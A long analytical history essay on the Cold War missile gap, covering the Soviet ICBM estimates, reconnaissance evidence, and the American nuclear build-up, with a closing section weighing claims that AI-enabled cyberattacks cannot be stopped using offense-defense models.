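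Parkinson and Potter count 36 dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 estimate and observe that they supported each service's short-term interests. A high estimate of the Soviet force strengthened the Air Force's case for more bombers and missiles, while a low one suited the Army and Navy, which were competing for the same money. But the Army and Navy were much nearer the truth, so a service's interest in a number is a reason to check it rather than dismiss it. British analysts, who had no stake in the American defence budget, worked from much the same raw evidence. Their estimates were closer for ICBMs but poor for medium-range missiles.

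### What finding nothing was worth

By early 1960 the Air Force had a long list of suspected launch sites, which it was slow to share. When the other agencies obtained the list, a working group reviewed about 95 sites. The group confirmed one, the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan. It rated none of the others as probable, four as possible and twelve as undetermined, and it judged the rest doubtful or ruled them out.

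Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's work on missile production, was puzzled by how few signs there were of a large Soviet missile force. American contractors had told him what it took to deploy missiles in the United States. By that standard, the Soviets would need up to half a million construction workers and many factories to deploy 500 missiles. He could explain the lack of visible launch sites, because U-2 photographs did not cover large areas of the country, but he could not explain the lack of evidence for so much construction and manufacturing.

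The estimators nevertheless decided, in the CIA review's account, that they could not take an absence of firm evidence to mean an absence of missiles. This is true as far as it goes, but finding nothing can still make some possibilities much less likely. Suppose the Soviets have k launch complexes scattered at random among the likely areas, and that American cameras have covered a share c of those areas. The chance of finding none of the complexes is

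(1 − c)ᵏ

Analysts later learned that the Soviets were building complexes of about eight launchers. Three complexes would hold about 24 launchers, and twenty would hold about 160, roughly the number the CIA expected by mid-1961.

| Share of likely areas photographed | Chance of missing all of 3 complexes | Chance of missing all of 20 complexes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 12% |
| 20% | 51% | 1% |
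| 50% | 13% | about one in a million |

If photographs cover a tenth or a fifth of the likely areas and show no launchers, they are weak evidence against a force of 24 launchers but strong evidence against one of 160. The formula overstates the chance of finding a launcher, because cloud can hide a site and analysts can fail to recognise one. The Soviets might also have put their missiles where U-2s could not easily go. But pilots flew over the places that analysts thought most suspicious, and finding nothing there is stronger evidence than finding nothing in a random search.

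The Army's intelligence chief made this argument in a footnote to the August 1960 estimate. He objected that much of the direct evidence was negative, and that setting it aside as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation". The Air Force answered that the missiles must be somewhere else. It had some reason to think so, because the Soviets hid their missile sites carefully. They had begun one ICBM complex, at Plesetsk in the north, in the late 1950s, and American analysts still listed it only as possible in 1960. But if analysts take every empty photograph to mean that the missiles are somewhere else, only a complete search can count as evidence that the missiles don't exist.

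The CIA's later summary, *What was the Missile Gap?*, calls the estimates "reasonable, although erroneous". That seems fair for 1957, when the Soviets had just tested an ICBM and nobody knew what they would do next. It is too generous for the 1960 estimates, because the Army had by then put the right objection in writing.

### Khrushchev's boasts

The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev tried to convince the Americans that he had a large ICBM force. His government had gained some credibility because TASS's *Announcement of Soviet ICBM Test* (1957) was true, and American estimators noted that December that Moscow had usually based such statements on "actual performance". In February 1959 Khrushchev declared that the Soviet Union had "organized the mass production" of ICBMs, and by June the CIA's analysts were treating this as a fact. That November he said that a single factory had produced 250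 rockets with hydrogen warheads in a year. In the summer of 1960 the Soviet Union had only four launchers that could fire an ICBM.

Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who spied for Britain and the United States, told his handlers in the spring of 1961 that Khrushchev was deliberately trying to make the world believe in a tremendous ICBM programme when the real one hardly existed. Penkovsky knew Khrushchev's motives only at second hand. But his account fits the launcher count, and it is hard to see how the head of the government could have been honestly mistaken about a programme so small and so important.

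In late 1958 Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to accept his terms on Berlin, and his threats were more credible if they believed he could destroy American cities. Like Hitler, who claimed air parity with Britain in 1935, he gained by looking stronger than he was and could rely on secrecy to keep others from checking.

Khrushchev's boasts were also partly true. By September 1961, according to the State Department records, the agencies estimated that the Soviets had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of NATO targets in Europe. Soviet factories clearly could make rockets in large numbers, but Khrushchev misled people about how far they could fly. The agencies had forecast 250 medium-range launchers for mid-1961, which was nearly right. Compared with intercontinental missiles, they had far more tests of medium-range missiles to study, and the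 Soviets deployed them on the scale that the tests suggested.

### Alsop, Symington and the Senate

In 1959 the columnist Joseph Alsop, citing classified intelligence, claimed that the Soviets might have 1,500 ICBMs by 1963, against 130 American ones. Even the Air Force, in its dissent of February 1960, expected only 800. Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator from Missouri and former secretary of the Air Force, accused the administration of manipulating its estimates to mislead the public.

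He could point to a real change in the estimates. In 1959 the defence secretary, Neil McElroy, had testified that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no gap, because the agencies now considered what the Soviets intended to do rather than what they could do. To a suspicious listener, officials seemed to have removed the gap by redefining it in an election year.

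On 29 January 1960 Lyndon Johnson, who led the Democrats in the Senate, called Allen Dulles before two committees to explain "why the yardstick for measuring this threat was changed". Dulles replied that the agencies had more evidence about the Soviet programme, not simply a new yardstick. He said that 15 of the 21 successful long-range tests had taken place in 1959, and that the Soviets probably had "a few, say ten" missiles ready to fire. The senators' counsel questioned him sharply, but he could not tell them that the CIA had photographs of Soviet territory.

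The senators were right to be wary of an estimate based on intentions, because American planners could not know what Khrushchev intended and he could change his plans overnight. But in 1961 the agencies thought that a Soviet launch complex took more than 18 months to complete, so what the Soviets could have by mid-1961 depended largely on what they had begun by early 1960. With enough photographs of construction, analysts could determine that without guessing at motives.

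### What Eisenhower could say

Eisenhower had very few photographs. He approved each U-2 flight himself, sometimes crossing out part of the route with a pencil, and he allowed hardly any flights in 1958 and 1959. The Soviets had tracked the aircraft from the start and protested to Washington. Eisenhower said that if they had flown such missions over America, the reaction would have been "drastic". In February 1960 advisers urged him to use the U-2 as much as possible. He answered that his great asset at the coming summit with Khrushchev was his reputation for honesty, and that the Soviets could ruin it by displaying a captured U-2 in Moscow.

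A flight that month found no missile sites. The Air Force still held that the Soviets might have deployed as many as 100 missiles, while the CIA, Army and Navy doubted that they had deployed any. Eisenhower agreed to a few more flights to settle the matter. On 1 May 1960 Francis Gary Powers set out to fly across the Soviet Union, with suspected ICBM sites at Yur'ya and Plesetsk on his route. A Soviet missile brought down his U-2 near Sverdlovsk before he reached either site. The Soviets displayed the wreckage, the summit collapsed, and the United States never flew a U-2 over the Soviet Union again.

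Until that day Eisenhower had good reasons to stay silent. If he had published the pictures, he would have admitted to violating Soviet airspace and embarrassed the allies who lent him airfields. He would also have shown the Soviets which areas the cameras had covered, and so where they could hide missiles more safely. Baldwin had faced a similar problem with radar.

The whole world knew about the U-2 after May 1960, so secrecy no longer fully explains why Eisenhower did not refute the missile gap. The plane's photographs covered only part of the Soviet Union, so they did not disprove the gap, though historians sometimes write as if they did. His intelligence agencies had studied the photographs and still forecast 150 Soviet launchers by the middle of 1961. He could fairly have announced that nobody had found a single Soviet ICBM in the field, but critics would have replied that nobody had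 looked in most of the places where one might be, and that the loss of Powers's U-2 had just shown how hard it was to look. Eisenhower waited until 12 January 1961, eight days before he left office, to tell Congress that the bomber gap had always been a fiction and the missile gap "shows every sign of being the same".

### What Kennedy knew

The Democrats nominated Kennedy for president in July 1960, with Johnson as his running mate. Kennedy had been warning of the missile gap for two years and made it a theme of his campaign. Eisenhower arranged for officials, including Dulles, to brief both men. Some writers conclude that Kennedy learned that summer that there was no gap and kept making the claim because it won votes.

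The simplest version of this claim cannot be right, because the people briefing Kennedy did not know the truth. The agencies approved their August estimate within days of Dulles's meeting with him. The CIA's preferred figure of 150 Soviet launchers by mid-1961 was several times the number of ICBMs the United States would have ready by then, so Dulles could not honestly have said that there would be no gap. According to Dulles's own record of the meeting, when Kennedy asked how the country stood in the missile race, Dulles told him that the Defense Department was the authority on that question.

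But Kennedy could have learned a good deal that did not support his speeches. The agencies thought that the Soviets had only about ten missiles at the time. They had found no launch site outside the test range, and two of the three armed services expected far fewer missiles than the CIA did. Nobody has shown how much of this reached Kennedy. Robert McNamara, who became his defence secretary, later said that Kennedy had another source, Symington, who gave him the Air Force's figures.

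The best evidence that Kennedy sincerely believed in the missile gap comes from about the time he took office, when the engineer Jerome Wiesner told him that it was a fiction. Kennedy reportedly swore, more in anger than in relief. He would hardly have been angry if he had known all along, although he might have been angry at losing a useful issue. He probably believed in the gap and had little wish to test that belief before the election. It was reasonable for him to repeat a forecast that most of the agencies shared in some form, but harder to justify presenting it as settled when the government's own experts were disputing it in 36 footnotes.

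### Finding the launchers

The United States began trying to photograph the Soviet Union from space in 1959, in a secret programme called Corona. The satellite ejected its exposed film in a capsule, which came down by parachute until an aircraft caught it in mid-air. After a long run of failures, the first mission to return usable pictures went up in August 1960 with 20 pounds of film. It covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together but settled nothing about ICBMs. A second successful mission, in December, photographed the site at Plesetsk.

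Corona's early pictures were much less sharp than the U-2's, so analysts had to know what to look for. They had learned this largely from the test range at Tyuratam. The first Soviet ICBM, which the Americans called the SS-6, weighed about 500,000 pounds, and U-2 photographs showed railway tracks running right up to its launch pad. Analysts therefore searched along the railways. In April 1960, the last successful U-2 flight photographed a new pair of pads at Tyuratam with a road but no railway, which suggested a smaller missile. The Soviets built their launch sites in the field to much the same plans as those at Tyuratam, so analysts could recognise the layouts when satellites photographed them in the forests in the summer of 1961.

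American analysts also learned about the new missile, the SS-7, from an accident. In October 1960 one exploded at Tyuratam during preparations for its first test, killing Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, and many others. The Soviet government blamed an air crash. The analysts noticed a burst of flights into Tyuratam the next day, followed by three months without a launch, and gradually worked out what had happened. Testing resumed in February 1961.

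The SS-7 explained why there had been so few missiles to find. The SS-6 was powerful and reliable, but its fuel system made it hard to keep ready, and it needed an enormous amount of ground equipment. The agencies concluded that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a handful and wait for a better missile. The estimators had taken continued SS-6 tests as proof that the Soviets meant to deploy it widely, but the Soviets also needed it to launch their spacecraft. In 1959 the CIA had asked the Hyland panel whether the Soviets might be putting space flight ahead of missiles, but the panel did not doubt that they would deploy the SS-6.

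Penkovsky's reports supported the same conclusion, but the agencies did not yet trust them enough to overturn an estimate. In June 1961 the agencies cut their figure for that summer to between 50 and 100 launchers. They still could not tell whether they had found so few launchers because the Soviets were hiding them or because few existed.

Satellite pictures from June and July settled the question. By September the agencies judged that they had good coverage of more than half the areas where the Soviets were most likely to put ICBMs. They had found five confirmed or possible complexes, three of which they had already suspected, including the two on Powers's route. The other two, near Kostroma and Yoshkar-Ola, were a surprise, so the Air Force had been right that the Soviets could build sites without anyone noticing. But many of the previously suspected sites turned out to be empty.

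On 21 September 1961 the agencies estimated that the Soviets had 10 to 25 launchers. They also made a new forecast of 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, based on a count of construction work. For the low end, they assumed six complexes under construction and two more about to start, each with eight launchers, plus the ten launchers that might already exist. That came to 74, which they rounded to 75. For the high end, they assumed eight complexes under construction, four about to start and 25 existing launchers, a total of 121, which they rounded to 125. The Soviets had 91 launchers in mid-1963, so the method worked well once the estimators had construction to count. Walsh's office dissented once more. It put the force at about 50 and called it a "serious threat" to America's bombers.

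### Taking it back

On 6 February 1961, less than three weeks after taking office, McNamara told reporters at a background briefing that he had found no missile gap. By one later account, he added that if there was a gap, it was in America's favour. He and his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, had gone through the satellite photographs themselves and had not found the large launchers they expected. The reporters hurried out to file the story, but two days later Kennedy told a press conference that it was too early to judge whether there was a gap.

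McNamara was right, but Kennedy described the evidence more accurately. On 14 February Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Board of National Estimates, drafted a note for Dulles to use in briefing Congress. Kent wrote that the evidence on production and deployment was so poor that the analysts "would prefer to pass over it completely" and give no numbers. They gave numbers only because the weapon was too important to leave out. He called it an "unpleasant fact" that nobody knew how many ICBMs the Soviets had.

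After the September estimate, doubt was much harder to defend. Alsop published its main finding within four days, telling readers that the estimated maximum had fallen from about 200 missiles to well under 50, "not nearly enough" for a surprise attack. He had done as much as any journalist to spread the idea of the gap, but he dropped it when the evidence changed.

Gilpatric gave the official version on 21 October 1961, in a speech to business leaders at Hot Springs, Virginia. Without mentioning satellites, he said that even after a Soviet surprise attack, the United States could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviets could deliver by striking first. This addressed Wohlstetter's fear about how much would survive an attack, as well as the number of missiles on each side. Khrushchev had put up the Berlin Wall two months earlier, and Kennedy's officials wanted him to understand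 that they no longer believed his boasts. The speech showed that a government could publish its conclusion and keep the source secret, but Eisenhower had never had a conclusion that all his agencies except the Air Force would support.

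## What the missile gap paid for and who gained authority, 1957 to 1967

When Gilpatric spoke in October 1961, the United States had no Minuteman missiles, its new solid-fuelled ICBMs, ready to fire. Six years later it had 1,000. The alarm about Soviet missiles helped win funding for them and changed who controlled American weapons, though some of this would have happened without the alarm.

### Eisenhower's increases

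Eisenhower approved far less than the extra $12 billion a year that the Gaither panel wanted at its programme's peak. The Defense Department's authority to commit money was $41.1 billion in fiscal year 1958, which began three months before Sputnik. It rose to $42.1 billion the next year, then fell to $40.2 billion. The 1958 figure includes some extra money that Congress voted after Sputnik, but the alarm still changed the total very little.

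The alarm had more effect on how the department spent the money. McElroy, then defence secretary, sped up work on the Atlas and Titan ICBMs and on Polaris, a missile fired from submerged submarines. All three programmes had begun before Sputnik. In February 1958 he let the Air Force start developing Minuteman. The clearest result of the alarm was McElroy's order to produce two medium-range missiles, Thor and Jupiter, before they had finished their tests. The United States put Thors in England and Jupiters in Italy and Turkey.

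### What Kennedy added

Kennedy ordered a faster Polaris programme on 30 January 1961, a week before McNamara told reporters that he had found no missile gap. According to Shapley's biography of McNamara, *Promise and Power*, seven weeks after that briefing Kennedy announced a second acceleration, to 29 submarines with 464 missiles. Eisenhower had planned for 19 submarines. Kennedy's government also put about half the bombers on 15-minute alert, which directly addressed RAND's worry about a surprise attack and required no new aircraft.

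The *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* set out a longer plan that September. The table compares that plan with what the Air Force and Navy wanted and with the force of 1967.

| Missiles in 1967 | Services' request | McNamara's plan of 1961 | Actual force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman in silos | 2,300 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Minuteman on trains | 300 | 100 | 0 |
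| Polaris | 720 | 656 | 656 |
| Atlas and Titan | 249 | 231 | 54 |
| Total | 3,569 | 1,887 | 1,710 |

The Air Force got well under half the Minuteman missiles it had asked for. McNamara estimated that the forces the services proposed would cost about $10 billion more over five years than his own plan.

The cost of the whole build-up is harder to isolate. McNamara (1964) said the government had spent $30 billion more on defence for fiscal years 1962 to 1965 than it would have at the earlier level, but that sum also paid for five more combat-ready army divisions, transport aircraft and much else. Whalen (1967) wrote in *Systems of Nuclear Defense* that spending on strategic forces peaked at $11.2 billion in fiscal 1962 and fell to $6.8 billion by 1966.

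### Why the build-up went on

McNamara's plan did not depend on a missile gap. He put the Soviet force at 25 to 50 ICBM launchers, somewhat above the agencies' latest estimate, and described its growth as "deliberately paced". He still rejected what he called minimum deterrence, a force that could destroy Soviet cities after a surprise attack but do little else. He wanted to be able to strike Soviet bases and missiles as well, to limit the damage if war broke out by accident. He also thought a smaller force would make an American nuclear response to an attack on Europe less likely, leaving the allies more exposed.

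This strategy needed many more weapons because it made every Soviet missile site a target. McNamara's list for 1967 had 1,350 to 2,200 aim points, including 200 in cities and industry. At the high end, half of the aim points were hardened missile sites, although he had no evidence that the Soviets were hardening any. They later hardened large numbers of them. Shapley recounts that the military then used McNamara's targeting strategy to argue for more missiles than he wanted.

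McNamara answered that the services' larger force would run into "strongly diminishing returns". His calculations support this for cities. In the middle case for 1967, either force would destroy 79% of the floor space in Soviet urban industry. But if everything else went badly, the larger force would do much better against military targets, destroying 97% of unprotected ICBM sites compared with 43% for McNamara's. If America needed to hit Soviet forces, as he had just argued, the services had a better case than he allowed.

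Decisions the government had made in previous years also accounted for 78% of the $8.9 billion that McNamara wanted for strategic forces in fiscal 1963.

Within a week of taking office, McNamara had heard that a smaller force might be enough to deter an attack. On 26 January 1961, according to the State Department, a team of analysts told him that the United States could keep a strong retaliatory force even against threats "larger by far" than intelligence indicated. Shapley says that the study behind the briefing found that about 200 Polaris missiles would be enough. In *The Best and the Brightest* (1972), the journalist David Halberstam writes that White House advisers told Kennedy he needed fewer Minuteman missiles, and that McNamara agreed but said 950 was the smallest number he could take to Congress without getting "murdered". Halberstam's story rests on memory, but it fits the pressure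 McNamara was under.

McNamara (1967) gave the public a different explanation in his "Mutual Deterrence" speech, delivered in San Francisco on 18 September. He said planners had to assume a "worst plausible case". In 1961 the Soviets had few missiles but enough industry to build many, so America built up its own arsenal in case they did. He admitted that with more accurate information about Soviet plans, "we simply would not have needed to build as large a nuclear arsenal", but he still thought that what officials knew at the time justified the decision.

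He also said how large the surplus was. American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and 400 of them, if they reached the Soviet Union, would destroy over a third of its population and half its industry. So the force could do that much damage even if four in five weapons failed to arrive.

McNamara said he had lacked information about Soviet plans. Satellites had corrected the count of existing launchers by September 1961, but photographs could not show what Soviet leaders would decide in 1963. But he had told Kennedy in 1961 that if the Soviets built more than even the Air Force feared, America would find out in time to respond. A new Minuteman would take about 26 months to order and install, and the factories would soon be able to make more than 60 a month. The same warning time could have justified building a smaller force and waiting to see what the Soviets built. Ignorance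 of Soviet plans therefore explains only part of the build-up, and McNamara's targeting strategy and Congress probably explain much of the rest.

Johnson, by then president, was blunter in 1967, in remarks he asked his listeners not to quote. He said that before the satellite photographs, "we were building things we didn't need to build".

### New powers in Washington

The Defense Reorganization Act of August 1958 changed how orders reached American forces. Until then, one service had acted as executive agent for each unified command, which combined forces from several services. Orders to the Pacific, for example, went through the Navy. Under the new law, the president and defence secretary commanded these forces directly and the Joint Chiefs of Staff passed on their orders, while the services continued to recruit, train and equip the forces. The law also created a director of defence research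 and engineering, who could supervise the services' weapons projects. McNamara inherited these powers and used them to resist the services' requests for missiles.

Eisenhower had wanted this kind of reform for years. He had commanded the Allied forces in western Europe during the war, and he had already reorganised the Defense Department once, in 1953. Sputnik helped him persuade Congress, because the Soviets had reached orbit while the Army and Air Force were developing rival medium-range missiles. Even then, Congress preserved the service chiefs' right to bring it their complaints, which Eisenhower called "legalized insubordination". The alarm probably brought the reform forward by several years.

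Two new agencies owed more to the Sputnik satellites than to any forecast of Soviet missile numbers. In February 1958 the Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA) to take charge of space and missile-defence projects that the services were fighting over. NASA opened that October, absorbing an existing aeronautics agency of about 8,000 people and putting most non-military space work under civilians. ARPA lost its civilian space projects to NASA and, in 1959, most of its military space projects to the Air Force, and it turned to longer-term research. The United States already had a scientific satellite programme, so it might have created a civilian space organisation without Sputnik, but hardly as quickly.

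### Permission in advance

A surprise attack on Washington might kill the president or cut his communications before he could order a response. Eisenhower therefore told senior commanders in advance when they could use nuclear weapons without asking him. In 1998 the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, made public the first documentary proof of this in *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority*, which it assembled from declassified files.

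The missile gap did not cause this change. *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, a 1958 note between two of Eisenhower's security officials, records that the president approved the use of nuclear weapons in air defence in April 1956 and a broader authorisation on 22 May 1957, more than four months before Sputnik. Officials then spent two years on the detailed instructions. Eisenhower had approved a version, subject to revision, by early 1959, according to the National Security Archive, and the instructions were in force by the end of that year.

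The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* contains the orders to the head of the bomber force. He could act only when the urgency of the situation "clearly does not permit a specific decision by the President", or by someone empowered to take the president's place. Soviet missiles on their way to the United States would qualify if nobody could reach the president, and so would a sudden attack on major American forces in Europe. Eisenhower worried about "giving license" to commanders, according to the National Security Archive, and limited how far down they could pass the authority. The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* reported that the files suggest Kennedy and Johnson left the instructions in place.

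Under this arrangement, an enemy could no longer prevent retaliation by killing the president, but a general who wrongly believed Washington had been destroyed could start a nuclear war. Because Eisenhower kept the instructions secret, they could deter the Soviets only if Soviet leaders guessed that they existed.

Fear of surprise attack therefore helped the defence secretary take control of budgets, research and the normal chain of command, but it also gave officers in the field more authority to use nuclear weapons. Kennedy took back some of that authority in 1962, when he ordered electronic locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe.

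### Cuba

That year Khrushchev secretly sent medium-range missiles to Cuba. Many historians think American superiority helped prompt him. Few of his missiles could reach America, and Gilpatric's speech, which Kennedy had approved according to Time, had exposed his boasts. The Soviets planned to put 40 launchers in Cuba. Whalen puts the Soviet ICBM force just after the crisis at fewer than 75, so the Cuban launchers would have increased the number of Soviet missiles able to reach the United States by at least half.

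Khrushchev said later that he mainly wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion. He had reason to expect one, because the United States had backed a failed landing by Cuban exiles in 1961. But troops and short-range weapons would have suited that purpose. Missiles that could reach Washington make more sense if he also wanted to improve the nuclear balance, and he gave both motives in his memoirs.

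The build-up of 1961 can have played only a limited part in this, because most of the new weapons had not yet arrived. McNamara's plan showed 1,565 bombers in service by mid-1962, but only 222 ICBMs and Polaris missiles, and no Minuteman. He recalled in an interview, WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, that the United States then had about 6,000 strategic warheads to the Soviet Union's 300. That lead came mostly from bombers the United States had bought in the 1950s. But Khrushchev could see that hundreds of missiles were on order.

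The Jupiter missiles in Turkey are a stronger link between the alarm of 1957 and the Cuban missile crisis. They gave Khrushchev a precedent for putting missiles next to his rival, and Kennedy secretly promised to remove them as part of the settlement.

### The Soviet build-up

The Soviet force grew from fewer than 75 ICBMs after the crisis to about 470 by October 1966. By late 1968 it roughly equalled America's land-based force of just over 1,000, according to *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity*, a 1968 broadcast commentary. Many of the new missiles stood in silos. In the *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara took this as a sign that the Soviets wanted to survive an American first strike.

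He always denied that America had sought the ability to make such a strike. In 1961 he had advised Kennedy against trying, partly because the Soviets would find it intolerable and might start an arms race. But he had also asked for a force that could hit hundreds of Soviet missile sites. He meant to use it after a Soviet attack, but nobody in Moscow could be sure of that. Soviet planners judging by American capabilities would have made the same kind of inference American estimators had made about them.

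It is harder to show that the Soviets were only reacting. By 1966, American strategic spending had fallen nearly 40% from its peak, just as Soviet deployment accelerated. Missile orders take years to fill, which explains some of the delay, but the Soviets kept adding ICBMs long after the American total stopped rising. In a 2021 collection on these years, the National Security Archive concludes that neither superpower would accept an inferior position and that both looked for an advantage. The American build-up probably made the Soviet one faster and larger, but the Soviet government had just backed down over Cuba and had its own reasons to build more missiles.

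The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* finds that in the 1960s American estimators tended to forecast too few Soviet missiles, because they did not expect Soviet leaders to sacrifice so much to match or exceed the United States. Only a few years earlier, the agencies had forecast far too many.

### Silos and submarines

The best argument for the build-up is that it ended the danger Wohlstetter had described. McNamara (1963) told the NATO allies that in 1961 American forces had been concentrated on fixed, unprotected bases, and that many were now dispersed, underground or hidden at sea.

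The formula for attacks on bomber bases shows how much this mattered. Suppose a warhead must land within half a mile of a silo to destroy the missile inside, and half the attacker's missiles land within a mile of their target. A working missile then has a 16% chance of success:

1 − 0.5^((0.5 ÷ 1)²) = 0.16

To destroy nine in ten Minuteman silos, the attacker would have to fire about 13 working missiles at each silo, or some 13,000 in all. An attack on the bomber bases would take 190 to 520 missiles.

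Silos lose this protection as missiles become more accurate. If the typical error falls from a mile to a quarter of a mile, a working missile's chance of destroying a silo rises to 94%, so the attacker needs only about one per silo. Submarines do not have this weakness. Time's *The Atomic Arsenal* reported in 1963 that virtually all the Polaris missiles would survive an attack that destroyed many Minutemen.

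Weapons that could survive an attack also gave a president more time to decide, because a submarine captain, unlike a bomber crew on an open airfield, could wait for days. This reduced the need to act on an uncertain warning, which in turn removed some of the need to give commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons.

But this is mainly an argument for how America based its weapons, and only partly for how many it bought. More silos do give the attacker more to destroy, but far fewer submarines and silos would still have made a first strike hopeless in the mid-1960s, when the Soviets had a few hundred ICBMs. And Eisenhower had started both Polaris and Minuteman before Kennedy took office.

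### Jobs and votes

In *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap* (2004), the historian Christopher Preble connects the claim's appeal to a domestic quarrel over Eisenhower's economic policy. Eisenhower relied on nuclear weapons partly because they let him spend less on conventional forces and keep the budget under control. Places that made conventional arms lost jobs as a result. Many Democrats thought the economy could afford more defence spending and would benefit from it. The missile gap let Kennedy accuse the administration of neglecting the country's safety and its workers, and propose higher defence spending as the answer to both.

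Preble's account helps explain why the spending continued after the gap was disproved, since towns still wanted defence contracts. It does not show that the issue won Kennedy the election. He won the popular vote by about 113,000 votes out of 68 million, so almost any issue could have decided it.

It also doesn't explain some of McNamara's choices. In September 1961 he turned down 45 more B-52 bombers and 18 more Titans, and offered the Air Force 100 Minuteman missiles in silos for the coming year instead of the 600 it had requested. A government mainly interested in contracts would have had less reason to refuse. The interests that Preble describes probably raised the number of missiles the country bought, but they don't explain well why so many were put in submarines and silos, because a contractor can make as much money from an exposed missile as from a protected one.

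## Claims that AI attacks cannot be stopped

Nobody could shoot down a Soviet missile in the 1960s, so the United States relied on forces that could survive an attack. Today's warnings that AI attacks cannot be stopped are mostly about hacking. They grew much louder on 7 April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* says the model had found and exploited zero-day flaws, which are unknown to a program's makers, in every major operating system and web browser.

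### No stable equilibrium

The entrepreneur Steve Blank argues in *Anthropic Mythos* that AI differs from earlier shocks to computer security because the threat will keep growing. After Edward Snowden disclosed American intelligence secrets in 2013, governments had about a decade to absorb the damage and return to something like normal. Blank expects AI hacking tools to improve exponentially, so a defender who responds once will soon fall behind again. He writes that "there's no stable equilibrium to return to". He predicts that within a year unskilled amateurs will have tools that only governments used to have. He expects the largest companies to get help securing their software, but regional hospitals, water utilities and school districts to stay exposed for years.

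He also puts numbers on the danger. If attackers' abilities double every four months, then after t months they have grown by a factor of

2^(t ÷ 4)

which is eight after one year and 64 after two. Blank concludes that a response that would be fast enough today will be eight times too slow in a year.

He gives no source for the four months, but the figure is close to a measurement by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable AI models. AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for the hacking tasks that models can complete on their own. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI calculated in February 2026 that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. At the faster pace, the length grows about sixfold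 in a year.

But a model that can handle tasks six times as long does not necessarily do six times the damage. Defenders can use AI too, and if their abilities double as quickly as the attackers', neither side gains on the other. Blank's factor of eight therefore applies only to defenders whose abilities do not improve.

Blank more or less accepts this. He limits the argument to defenders with "traditional tools", says they are not behind yet, and hopes that AI defences will eventually "create a new equilibrium". So he claims defenders cannot prevent attacks with their present methods, but says much less about whether they could survive those attacks. His phrase "cybersecurity apocalypse" suggests a stronger claim than he argues for.

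### When more searching helps the defender

If both sides have AI, the result depends partly on how many flaws are left to find. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe model an attacker and a defender who search the same software. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. Suppose the software has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, each at random. The defender misses a share of (N − D) ÷ N, so the attacker can expect to keep

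A × (N − D) ÷ N

Suppose there are ten flaws. If each side finds one, they have probably found different ones, and the attacker is left with an average of 0.9 flaws that the defender has not found. If each finds five, the attacker is left with 2.5 on average. If each finds nine, the average falls back to 0.9, and if each finds all ten, the attacker has none left. Better search tools on both sides therefore help the attacker until each side has found half the flaws, and help the defender after that.

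Garfinkel and Dafoe compare defence to building a wall along a border. An attacker can go around a wall that covers half the border, so a wall that covers all of it is far more than twice as useful. They doubt that missile defence works this way, but think that defence against drone swarms may.

The model leaves out several things. Programmers keep writing new code with new flaws in it, so defenders have to find flaws faster than programmers add them. The two sides may also find many of the same flaws, especially if they use similar AI tools, and this favours the defender. Finally, the model treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, although somebody still has to fix it. If defenders fix only a share f of the flaws they find, the attacker keeps

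A × (1 − f × D ÷ N)

| Flaws each side finds, out of ten | Attacker keeps if defenders fix all they find | If they fix half | If they fix a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 4.75 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 4.95 | 8.19 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 9 |

In the model, defenders must fix more than half of what they find to reach the second phase, in which more searching by both sides helps them. If they fix half or less, more searching always helps the attacker.

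### Nine arguments on each side

Hacking involves much more than finding flaws. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, searched the literature for general arguments about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage and found nine for each side.

| For the defender | For the attacker |
|---|---|
| Defenders design the network | Attackers need only one success |
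| Defenders can recover from an attack | Attackers choose the victim |
| Defenders can watch their own networks | Attackers choose the moment |
| Defenders can supply local resources | Attackers choose the goal |
| Attackers must get past every defence | Targets are easy to find |
| Defenders outnumber attackers | Defences have to be reliable |
| Attacks take time | Defenders have more bureaucracy |
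| Attacks risk escalation | Defenders have systematic weaknesses |
| Attackers are illegitimate | Defenders have systemic weaknesses |

An attacker may need only one success and still have to get past every defence to achieve it. Suppose a network has five layers of defence and an attacker has an even chance of passing each. The chance of passing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If the attacker tries a hundred such networks, the chance of getting into at least one is about 96%. Hackers will then almost always get in somewhere, even though any particular organisation will probably be safe. Baldwin's sentence about the bomber was ambiguous in the same way, since it could mean that some bombers would get through or that any given bomber would.

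The same calculation shows how AI could abruptly make attacks more likely to succeed. If better tools raise an attacker's chance of passing each layer from 50% to 80%, the chance of passing all five rises from 3% to 33%. At 95% per layer, it is 77%. Real layers are not independent, because one stolen password may open several, but a modest improvement at every layer can still make rare successes common.

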